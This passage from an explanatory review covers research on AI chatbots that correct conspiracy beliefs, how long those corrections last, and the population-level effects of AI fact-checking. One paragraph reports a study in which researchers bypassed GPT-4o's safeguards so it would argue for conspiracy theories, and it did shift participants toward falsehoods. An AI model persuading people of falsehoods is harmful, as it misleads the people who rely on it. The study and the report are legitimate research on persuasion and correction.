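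The study also had no group that judged the items for four weeks without a chatbot. The decline at the end of sessions came almost entirely from fake items, which could mean that people had stopped looking for signs of fabrication or that the fakes in the later sessions happened to be harder. Of the 105 people who joined, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten for failing attention checks, so the final sample was small and possibly unrepresentative.

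Even without a proven loss of skill, people may misjudge their progress. About a quarter of participants said they were improving while their performance declined, according to MIT News. The researchers recommend chatbots that ask guiding questions instead of immediately giving an answer. In their data, guiding questions were associated with better unaided detection of fakes. But this was one of many correlations they examined, and people who were already good at the task may have had different conversations with the chatbot.

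### How long corrections last

A chatbot can correct a particular belief even if it does not teach a general skill. The best-known evidence is a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and a chatbot argued against it with facts that addressed their reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still present two months later.

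Similar conversations have worked on other subjects. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. The conversations reduced confidence in those claims more than just telling people the claim was wrong, and the strongest believers changed most. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), reports a lasting reduction in antisemitic beliefs. The ADL campaigns against antisemitism and supported the research.

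These theories were old, so the models had plenty of evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first experiment had 472 participants and the second had 1,042, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event.

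The conversations lowered belief in the participant's chosen theory more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, by 7.0 points on a 0-to-100 scale in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. They also lowered it more than a list of known facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The effect did not reliably differ by party. When little was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts and more on advice to wait for evidence. This suggests a chatbot can reduce belief in a new conspiracy theory without claiming to know what happened.

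The team then looked for lasting effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police arrested another man who had been hiding near him with a gun. Participants who had discussed the first attack with the chatbot had about half the odds of the other participants of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second incident.

In a follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a month after the conversations, the researchers asked 872 of the participants about a shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about this attack. It did lower belief in general conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, though this effect was barely statistically significant. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance for the Kirk experiment but not for the Trump experiment, so the weaker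 Kirk result deserves more weight.

Both follow-ups tested whether correcting one belief makes people more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory, and the evidence is mixed. That is a harder test than whether the original correction lasted. Neither follow-up shows how long it lasted, because their questions were about different events.

These experiments also differ from ordinary fact-checking. The researchers told the model to persuade people, chose participants who held a particular belief and gave them several turns of conversation. Someone who reads a two-sentence reply from Grok sees much less argument, so the same reduction in belief may not occur or last.

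Language models can also persuade people of falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. In the first study, of 1,092 people, the model changed beliefs in both directions. When it argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

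The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and the model rebutted its own false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. A correction soon afterwards can therefore undo a false belief from a chatbot. But experiments like this can't show how long the belief would have lasted without a correction, because researchers cannot ethically leave participants misled.

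### The missing evidence about whole populations

These experiments measure how verdicts affect people who agreed to take part and were shown one. They don't show whether AI fact-checking has made the public better informed, which also depends on how many people see verdicts, which claims they ask about, and what they would have read otherwise.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey in which 32% of British chatbot users had used one to research politics or current affairs before the 2024 general election. Most of them found the answers useful and accurate. In its experiments, chatbots increased political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did, so giving a chatbot to people who would otherwise have searched the web may change their knowledge very little.

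A large effect on individuals can also be hard to detect across a population. Suppose a verdict reduces belief in a false claim by 7 points among people who see it, and one adult in 20 does. Average belief among all adults would fall by only 0.35 points. If beliefs varied as much as in the experiments by Costello and colleagues (a standard deviation of about 21 points), surveys before and after the verdict would need roughly 56,000 people each to detect this fall reliably. Even then, they could not show whether the verdict or other news had caused it.

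Verdicts can have indirect effects that individual experiments miss. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) found that personalised replies from an AI bot made beliefs more accurate in an experimental social network. But He and colleagues cite evidence that when some false posts carry a warning, people may assume that posts without one are true. A platform that checks only a small share of its posts could therefore improve beliefs about those posts while making people trust the rest more.

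Researchers have run very large trials of simpler measures. Glauser describes one that covered 33 million Facebook users and tested advertisements reminding people to think about accuracy. Among users who had previously shared misinformation, the reminders reduced further sharing by 2.6%. The trial measured sharing, not belief, and only for an hour after the advertisement.

A comparable trial of AI verdicts would randomly choose which users see a chatbot's replies, then survey both groups over several months. It would need to include both true and false claims and record what people read when they had no chatbot verdict. X could run such a trial with Grok, but outside researchers would need the company's cooperation.
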